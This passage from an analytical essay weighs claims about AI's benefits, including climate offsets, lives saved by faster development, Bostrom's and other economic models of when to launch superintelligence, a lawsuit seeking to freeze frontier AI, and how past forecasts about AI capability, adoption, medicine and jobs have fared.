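If the emissions cuts from AI grew by 140 million tons a year, they would reach the IEA's 1.4 billion tons in a decade. If they grew a quarter as fast, or were delayed by five years, the carbon debt would last much longer. Sterman and Turliuk add that repaying the debt does not undo all the harm, since some of the extra warming and damage lasts for decades to millennia. Sterman told MIT Sloan that AI by itself "does not solve, and may worsen the climate problem".

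The warming from these emissions is small, however. On the usual estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tons of carbon dioxide, ten years of data center emissions at 300 million tons a year would warm the planet by about a thousandth of a degree. A much greater danger is that people who expect AI to fix the climate will put off other emissions cuts. If the world is reducing emissions steadily to zero and delays the whole schedule by one year, it emits an extra 38 billion tons, more than data centers would emit in 120 years at that rate.

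### Carbon removal, an earlier bet

Governments have already come to rely on one technology, carbon removal, to clean up emissions later. It means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, for example by planting forests, filtering the air with machines, or burning crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Economists included it in the computer models they use to find the cheapest way to limit warming. *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), by Sabine Fuss and colleagues, examined 116 scenarios that would probably keep warming below 2°C, and 101 of them relied on large-scale carbon removal.

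The models rely on late removal partly because they discount future costs. At 5% a year, removing a ton for $200 in 50 years counts as about $17 today. A model that minimizes total cost will use that removal instead of cutting a ton now for $50, even though nobody has yet shown that removal will be possible at the necessary scale. Modelers were exploring what could work and did not mean to recommend a gamble, but their scenarios made it look as if a target could be met with slower cuts.

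Actual carbon dioxide removal is still small. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024), by Stephen Smith and colleagues, estimated that people remove about 2 billion tons a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods removed 1.3 million tons a year. Even if they had grown tenfold by 2026, they would offset less than 0.04% of energy emissions. Jacobin's essay says climate models project that carbon removal will grow about a thousandfold in two or three decades, which would require growth of 26% to 41% every year.

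Growth like that is possible, since the world's solar capacity grew more than a thousandfold between 2000 and 2024. But customers buy solar panels for the electricity, while almost nobody gains directly from paying to store carbon underground, so the industry depends largely on governments or companies willing to pay for it.

### Did the promise weaken emission cuts?

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argued that the expectation of a later technical remedy has weakened present emission cuts, an effect called mitigation deterrence. Their paper *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020) traces international climate policy since 1992. They found that in each period politicians and modelers redefined the target and adopted a new technological promise, from nuclear power and efficiency to capturing carbon at power plants and finally removing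 it from the air. Each promise made the problem look more manageable and helped governments postpone action.

The history fits their explanation but can't prove it. Governments had many other reasons to delay, including cost and pressure from fossil fuel companies, and might have cut emissions no faster without the idea of carbon removal. Including removal in the models may even have helped governments agree to more ambitious targets. Some removal will be necessary anyway, to balance emissions that are very hard to eliminate, such as those from farming.

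Experiments on individuals conflict on whether learning about a technological remedy weakens support for climate policy. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that Americans who read about carbon removal saw climate change as less of a threat, which slightly reduced their support for cutting emissions. In 2021 Todd Cherry and colleagues found that learning about a different remedy, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, made people more willing to support a carbon tax, perhaps because the drastic idea made the problem seem more serious. Neither experiment is much evidence of how ministers and companies would respond, and they make most of the decisions and have more to gain from delay.

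In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (2021), Neil Grant and colleagues used a climate and energy model to find the cheapest plan when large-scale carbon removal had a 20% chance of failing. That plan included extra emissions cuts of 3 to 17 billion tons in 2030 alone. If planners instead relied on carbon removal and it failed, warming exceeded the target by 0.2 to 0.3°C.

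AI has two advantages over carbon removal. People will pay for it regardless of its effect on the climate, and some of its emission savings are already real. But AI also adds to the emissions it is supposed to reduce, and the solution it promises is much less defined. Engineers can at least count the tons that a removal plant buries, whereas nobody can measure progress toward an unspecified breakthrough.

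So far, AI seems to have weakened climate policy mainly through its demand for electricity. Joshi reports that Australia's Climate Change Authority recommended a weaker 2035 target partly because of data centers, and that the US utility Duke Energy plans to run several coal plants for longer. Neither was counting on AI to make up for the emissions later, so these are not cases of mitigation deterrence. Schmidt's bet does count on that. The calculation by Grant and colleagues suggests that even someone who gives AI an 80% chance of delivering large emission cuts should want faster cuts now, to insure against the other 20%.

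## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

Supporters of faster AI development have a better argument than the one about climate. If AI will cure diseases, more people it would have saved will die with each year of delay. Those deaths are permanent and easy to overlook, because nobody can name the people who would have lived. The studies of closed reactors in Germany and Japan estimated deaths of this kind.

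The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the preventable deaths "a form of murder". Most people think killing is worse than failing to save, so the charge of murder needs more support than the claim that delay leads to deaths. Anyone who rejects that distinction must also call it murder to release an AI system that kills people when another year of testing would have prevented their deaths.

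Andreessen also hopes to make both intelligence and energy "too cheap to meter", and cites the Aral Sea as an example of environmental ruin under socialism. Central planning partly explains what happened to the Aral, but private companies also often ignore losses that others bear.

### What AI might do for medicine

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He predicted that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology would advance as much as it otherwise would in 50 to 100 years. He wrote that doctors could then prevent nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

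He starts from the observation that a few discoveries, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, drive most progress in biology. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, because some came long after they were possible. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

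Amodei says he used no rigorous method and expects to be wrong about many details. His lifespan forecast looks the weakest. He calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. But as he notes, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly of children. The gain is therefore poor evidence of how quickly anyone could slow aging.

The essay did not urge developers to hurry. Amodei thought market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. But if he is even partly right about the benefits, a delay would do great harm.

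### What a year of delay costs

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 6.2 million additional deaths. Amodei's forecast for cancer alone would mean more prevented deaths than that, since cancer kills about 10 million people a year.

Delay can also save lives if developers use the time to make AI less dangerous. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. A year's delay that results in 6.2 million deaths therefore saves more lives than it loses if it cuts this risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points (6.2 million divided by 8.2 billion).

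Whether a year could achieve that depends largely on the initial risk. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5%, a year's delay removes half a percentage point and saves 41 million lives on average. If it starts at 0.1%, the delay saves 820,000 lives on average but loses 6.2 million.

The calculation assumes that delaying AI by a year delays every cure by a year. That overstates the number of lives lost if clinical trials are the bottleneck. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European regulation, and warns that AI could overload the system. Speeding up trials might then save more lives than speeding up AI. Governments could also slow the most powerful general models while allowing narrower medical tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes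 of proteins.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes far larger benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the technology's dangers widely known, but he now argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette, because without it everyone alive today will die anyway, most of them within decades.

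In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cuts everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, it kills everyone. If the chance of that is x, launching superintelligence gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33%.

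Those limits apply only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence. For the choice between launching now and later, Bostrom assumes that safety work steadily reduces the risk. Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone, r the rate at which safety work reduces P, m₀ today's yearly death rate and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. The best time to launch is when

r × P = m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

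The left side is the yearly fall in risk from waiting. The right side is the yearly chance of dying during the wait, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. The small deduction, m₁, is there because people are still living ordinary lives while they wait. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the resulting delays:

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
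| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the model is after eight months, when the chance of killing everyone is still almost 19%.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that people face a constant risk of death. Bostrom sets today's death rate at 2.5% a year because that gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but most people face a low risk for decades and a high one in old age. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the people alive, which is less than a third of the rate in the model. Putting 0.76% into his formula changes the recommended delay from eight months to about 11 years. The right delay is probably a little shorter,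 since death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, but still much closer to ten years than to eight months.

The same correction matters when comparing his assumptions with the invented example. At the actual death rate, a year's delay means that 0.76% of people lose 1,400 years each, an average of 10.6 years per living person. Subtracting the year of ordinary life people live while waiting leaves 9.6 years, or about 0.7% of 1,400.

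| What AI would do | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay | Initial risk that justifies it, if a year removes a tenth of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths, adding 10 years to each life (extinction costs 40 years each) | 0.02 points | 0.2% |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths, counting every life equally | 0.08 points | 0.8% |
| Give everyone 1,400 years, at the actual death rate | 0.7 points | 6% |
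| Give everyone 1,400 years, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.4 points | 20% |

(In the last two rows, the middle column assumes a low initial risk. A higher risk makes the benefit less certain, so a smaller fall is enough to justify waiting.)

Very long lives make the case for speed much stronger. But they also increase what people would lose in a catastrophe, so once the promised lifespan is long enough, extending it further hardly changes the break-even point. That point then depends mainly on how many people die during the wait.

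Other assumptions can reverse the advice. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once if all years of life count equally. If each later year counts for 3% less than the one before, it recommends waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it again recommends launching at once. If people also value additional years less as their lives get longer, it recommends waiting about four years. People can reasonably disagree about all of these assumptions.

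Bostrom also deliberately limits the model to people alive today. Adding another 10 billion people born later would lower the break-even point in the invented example from 0.08 to 0.03 points. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He tentatively advises reaching the necessary capability quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system. So, unlike Andreessen, he does not object to all slowing.

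Critics still see the paper as a case for haste. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances. He has a point about the practical effect, since the best policy in many of Bostrom's scenarios is to speed up development. The pause that makes this safer would come once the system was finished, when its owners would have the most to gain from releasing it.

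The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a company's launch of superintelligence. People also differ in how much they stand to gain from an early launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes to give everyone, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a few years. An 80-year-old has roughly a 1-in-20 chance of dying in the next year. Bostrom adds that sick and poor people generally have more to gain from launching early, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. For the poor, that gain depends on the new treatments reaching them promptly.

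### If rivals will build it anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei gave a different reason for not stopping. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would continue. If so, holding back would give up the benefits of AI without preventing the losses.

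This argument partly conflicts with the claim that slowing AI costs lives. Suppose the leading company stops for a year and a rival three months behind takes its place. The cures arrive three months late instead of a year late, so on the earlier assumptions the pause causes about 1.5 million deaths instead of 6.2 million. The more easily a rival can replace the company, the fewer deaths its pause causes.

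A pause could still cause another 41 million deaths on average if the rival is less careful and its system is half a percentage point more likely to kill everyone. The argument therefore depends on how careful the rival is, and every company can tell itself that it is more careful than its rivals.

An agreement covering every developer would avoid this problem, but Amodei sees no way to enforce one on authoritarian states. He does think democracies can slow those states down for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make them, and can use that time to build AI more carefully. If chip controls work that well, they could also help enforce an agreement, so some coordinated slowing looks more feasible than he first suggests.

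*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* questions whether losing the race to China would be as dangerous as Amodei believes. The essay argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, and that the relevant question is whether it is aggressive toward others. The distinction is sound, but a government's intentions can change faster than its rivals can catch up. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If that is even roughly right, a country would be unwise to rely on its rival's present restraint.

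The Soviet Union continued with nuclear excavation after the United States put off Chariot, and gained very little. A country that continued with AI while others paused could gain much more, so Chariot offers little reassurance about pausing AI. Pauses can also fail for reasons unrelated to a race. Bostrom warns that a ban with a national security exemption could move AI into secret military programs, and that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, developers could make a sudden, dangerous leap when it ended. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, though he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

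The industry's position may be shifting. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Ali Swenson, Associated Press, November 2026) reported that some chief executives of major AI companies now support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up.

### Three economic models

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast an economy should adopt a new, more productive technology that might do lasting harm. Each industry can switch to the technology, but if it turns out to be dangerous, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that it is safe. The best policy in the model is therefore to adopt it gradually and usually to speed up later.

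Suppose that adopting a technology a year early gains an industry 1 unit, but there is a 10% chance that the technology proves harmful during that year. If it does, the industry has a probability q of being unable to switch back, in which case it loses 30 units. The expected gain from adopting early is then 1 − 0.1 × 30 × q, or 1 − 3q. This is positive only when q is below one-third, so industries that can easily reverse the decision should adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power.

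Their result depends on people learning about the danger as time passes, whether or not they use the technology widely. This learning gives waiting its quasi-option value. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans instead assumed dependent learning, in which people discover harms only by using AI, so faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for speed is even stronger if people can reverse adoption once they find a problem.

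The right model depends on the harm. Testers can check before release whether a system gives dangerous instructions for making a virus, but they can't learn in a laboratory how millions of employers will respond to cheap artificial workers. Gans's argument is stronger for that second kind of harm, although a limited release might show much of how employers would respond. His argument fails for extinction because nobody would survive to use what had been learned.

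Charles Jones weighed economic growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people must decide how long to run it before turning it off for good. Another year is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of death, which is true while people value a year of life at less than ten times what they consume in a year. Jones estimates that people in the United States now value it at about six times their annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they value additional goods less and have more to lose by dying.

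How quickly it reaches ten depends on how fast additional consumption loses its value:

| Value of extra consumption | Time to run AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling adds the same well-being | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |

Economists use both assumptions, and they lead to very different policies. If the second is closer to the truth, a society that is already rich has little reason to risk extinction for more goods. But as Bostrom notes in his summary of the paper, people can accept a much greater total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Additional years of healthy life lose value more slowly than additional cars. The argument for speed therefore depends much more on medical benefits than on wealth.

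Jones also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If safety research could reduce it, people would have another reason to wait before turning AI on. On the other hand, Bostrom describes a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raises the risk at first, by making people rich enough to spend heavily on protection sooner.

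### Social losses that may be permanent

These models mostly compare lives and consumption. AI might also cause social losses that people could not reverse in their lifetimes, and Amodei himself has warned about several. He thinks there is a decent chance of significant and lasting job losses, and he fears an economy stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. He also thinks powerful AI could enable a deeper and potentially permanent form of dictatorship, with drone armies that obey unlawful orders and surveillance that can analyze everyone's lives.

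Losing a job can be temporary, since many people find new work and governments can replace lost income. But a 55-year-old translator may never work in her profession again, and a payment would not restore her career. Inequality is reversible in principle because governments can tax the winners, as Amodei proposes.

The most serious of these losses may be political power, because people would need it to correct the others. Amodei points out that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population. If companies and governments no longer need most people's work, those people can't win concessions by going on strike. They could still vote, but elections might matter less if a few extremely rich people controlled policy. According to Amodei, wealth is already more concentrated than in the Gilded Age. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of US output, equivalent to $600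 billion in today's economy, while Elon Musk had about $700 billion.

Nobody has completed cases from which to estimate the likelihood of these losses or of a doubled lifespan, so Amodei's warnings need the same skepticism as his promises. But waiting for clear evidence is especially risky when a harm would remove people's means of reversing it. An economic model that treats AI adoption as reversible would badly understate such a loss.

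### A lawsuit to stop new models

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Swenson, their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity. The nonprofits also reject the competition argument, arguing that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable.

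The nonprofits suing to freeze frontier AI are relying on California's law against unfair competition because no US law lets the public vote on whether companies should build superintelligence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. When the report came out, no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

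The law is not well suited to this purpose because private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. Fear of being killed by a future AI system is not enough. If the court decides that these groups have no right to sue, it may never consider whether the companies are imposing an unacceptable risk.

How much delay a court order caused would depend on its scope. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) says the lawsuit targets frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced models. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs, mentions advanced systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. An order limited to such systems could leave much medical research unaffected, whereas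 a ban on all new models would delay more of the promised cures, though neither would bind developers in China.

The nonprofits did not consult the patients who might benefit from faster progress, and the companies did not consult the people they may be endangering. A legislature could represent both groups better than a single judge can. Amodei proposes a law under which independent experts would test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and the government could block the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk. This would give the public, through its government, some power to refuse such risks, but only when a model is released. Some dangers could arise earlier, while a company is still training the model or using it for its own research.

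## Which promises about AI have been kept so far

It is too early to judge the promises that AI will cure most diseases or cancel out its own emissions. But researchers and executives have made promises about AI with deadlines since the 1950s, and many of those deadlines have passed. These promises cover what AI can do, how widely people will use it, and how much better off people will be. Forecasters may plausibly have been too cautious about AI's abilities while expecting its benefits to society too soon.

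Nobody keeps a complete list of promises about AI, and people remember the boldest ones best. The examples can therefore show which kinds of forecast went wrong and by how much, but not what share of all promises came true.

### What AI can do

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, have been both too early and too late. Those that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made in 1958 were far too early. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, both gave low odds to a success in mathematics that came on time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has made errors of both kinds. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored that scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and cited a survey of other forecasters.

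| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | 29 years too early |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022: 8% and at least 16% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Two companies' systems achieved it in July 2025 | Probably too cautious |
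| Survey of forecasters, 2025: 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of the year | 81% | Slightly too optimistic |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: pace of measurable progress in 2025 | About 65% of that pace, later revised to 75% | Too optimistic |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026: less than a 4% chance that AI is speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November | Estimated at 1.7-fold | Too cautious, if the estimate is right |

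Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by 1968. Programs have proved lesser results for decades. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

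AI has also improved quickly at unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

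Those scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A single score is therefore a poor measure of what a model can do, but even the lower figure is a huge improvement. The improvement isn't limited to one company. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard using an open model on one graphics card, with no internet access. Anyone who took the March scores as a guide to the end of the year was badly wrong, although a jump like this is not the same as beating a forecast.

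The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the group moved its forecasts only slightly earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that around 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

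Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

That is a striking change from people whose previous scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred, but it depends heavily on one rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration were as low as 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Nobody can check the revised forecast before the end of 2027.

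### How widely people use it

People adopted chatbots very quickly. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Businesses have been slower. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and between 9% and 10% two years later. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that adoption was still growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

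Forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the company reached about $20 billion. Respondents to the survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much in total as they did.

Promises about work were less accurate. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers took up coding agents quickly in 2025, but agents for everyday tasks such as booking travel struggled to find users. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said AI was writing that much of the code inside Anthropic, but it was not doing so worldwide.

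Even where AI writes most of the code, customers may not get more software. *The Wire* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks dated predictions about AI, describes a study that Ars Technica reported in October 2026. Coding agents in the study produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code and could not keep up.

### Medicine

According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested AI for both in randomized trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI risk score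 determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because screening may have missed them. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. ecancer overstates this result by reporting that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. An earlier result from the trial that it also reports, a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, is better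 supported.

These figures imply that screening with AI caught roughly 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, so finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not test whether AI prevents deaths.

AI can also weaken doctors' skills. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22% of those they performed without it afterward. The study was not randomized, so something else may have caused the drop. But a clinic that comes to depend on AI could find it hard to go back.

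Microsoft's *Science* study of October 2026 is better evidence that AI can diagnose illness than that it benefits patients. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that ask questions, order tests and debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians got 36% right with reference materials and 22% without. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

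The tests of Microsoft's diagnostic AI were all simulations. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that Microsoft's comparison left out the specialists or teams who normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

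In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use IBM's Watson system in its mission to eradicate cancer. The center spent $62 million on the project and shelved it before using it to treat patients. IBM sold its health data business in 2022.

### Radiologists and drivers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, Lund University describes breast radiology as a specialty in short supply. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also reports a lack of radiologists and an expected increase in their workload as countries screen more age groups.

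Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was wrong about timing but not direction. He was partly right about what AI could do, since it safely replaced many second readings in the Swedish trial. But radiologists also perform biopsies, choose which scans to order and advise other doctors. If medical schools had followed his advice, today's shortage would be worse, and it would take many years to train the missing specialists. Gommers made a much more modest promise, telling AJMC that AI could ease the pressure on radiologists and free them for other clinical work.

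Carmakers set dates for self-driving cars at about the same time. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. That October Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022, and Argo closed. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 it was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several US cities.

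Self-driving cars seem to be safer than human drivers where they operate. Waymo's own researchers found that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. But those miles are less than 0.002% of the roughly 3.2 trillion that Americans drive each year, so the large fall in road deaths that advocates promised has barely begun.

### Growth and jobs

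Building data centers has raised US output slightly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the boom had increased GDP by about 0.3%. Spending on data centers exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment. The estimated effect was about 0.6% when the accompanying rise in stock prices was included. Furman cautions that these estimates come from only one model.

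Building data centers would raise GDP for a while even if nobody ever used them, so that growth is not the benefit AI companies promised. The lasting benefit has to come from higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found small effects so far, and they think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

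The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are hard to judge. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade, which would make workers about 16% more productive by the end. But that decade starts only once adoption is widespread, so weak results today don't refute the estimate. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years, using a somewhat different measure of productivity. The evidence so far fits his forecast better, but doesn't rule out a later surge.

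In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, and Furman says the US economy was at full employment before the AI boom added to demand. The five-year mark is in 2030, so the warning could still prove correct.

Studies disagree about whether AI has begun to harm young workers' employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs, since the gap would be the same if employment fell by 11% in the exposed group and rose by 10% among their peers.

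*Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total staff. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests that a weak job market explains at least part of the decline.

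Employers can save money by not replacing people who leave, so AI would affect young applicants before it showed up in total employment. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what 35 did at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when he ran it. This is one manager's judgment about one office, but if he is right, AI would take over the work through which junior staff learned their profession, and employment figures can miss that loss.

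### Testing the hypothesis

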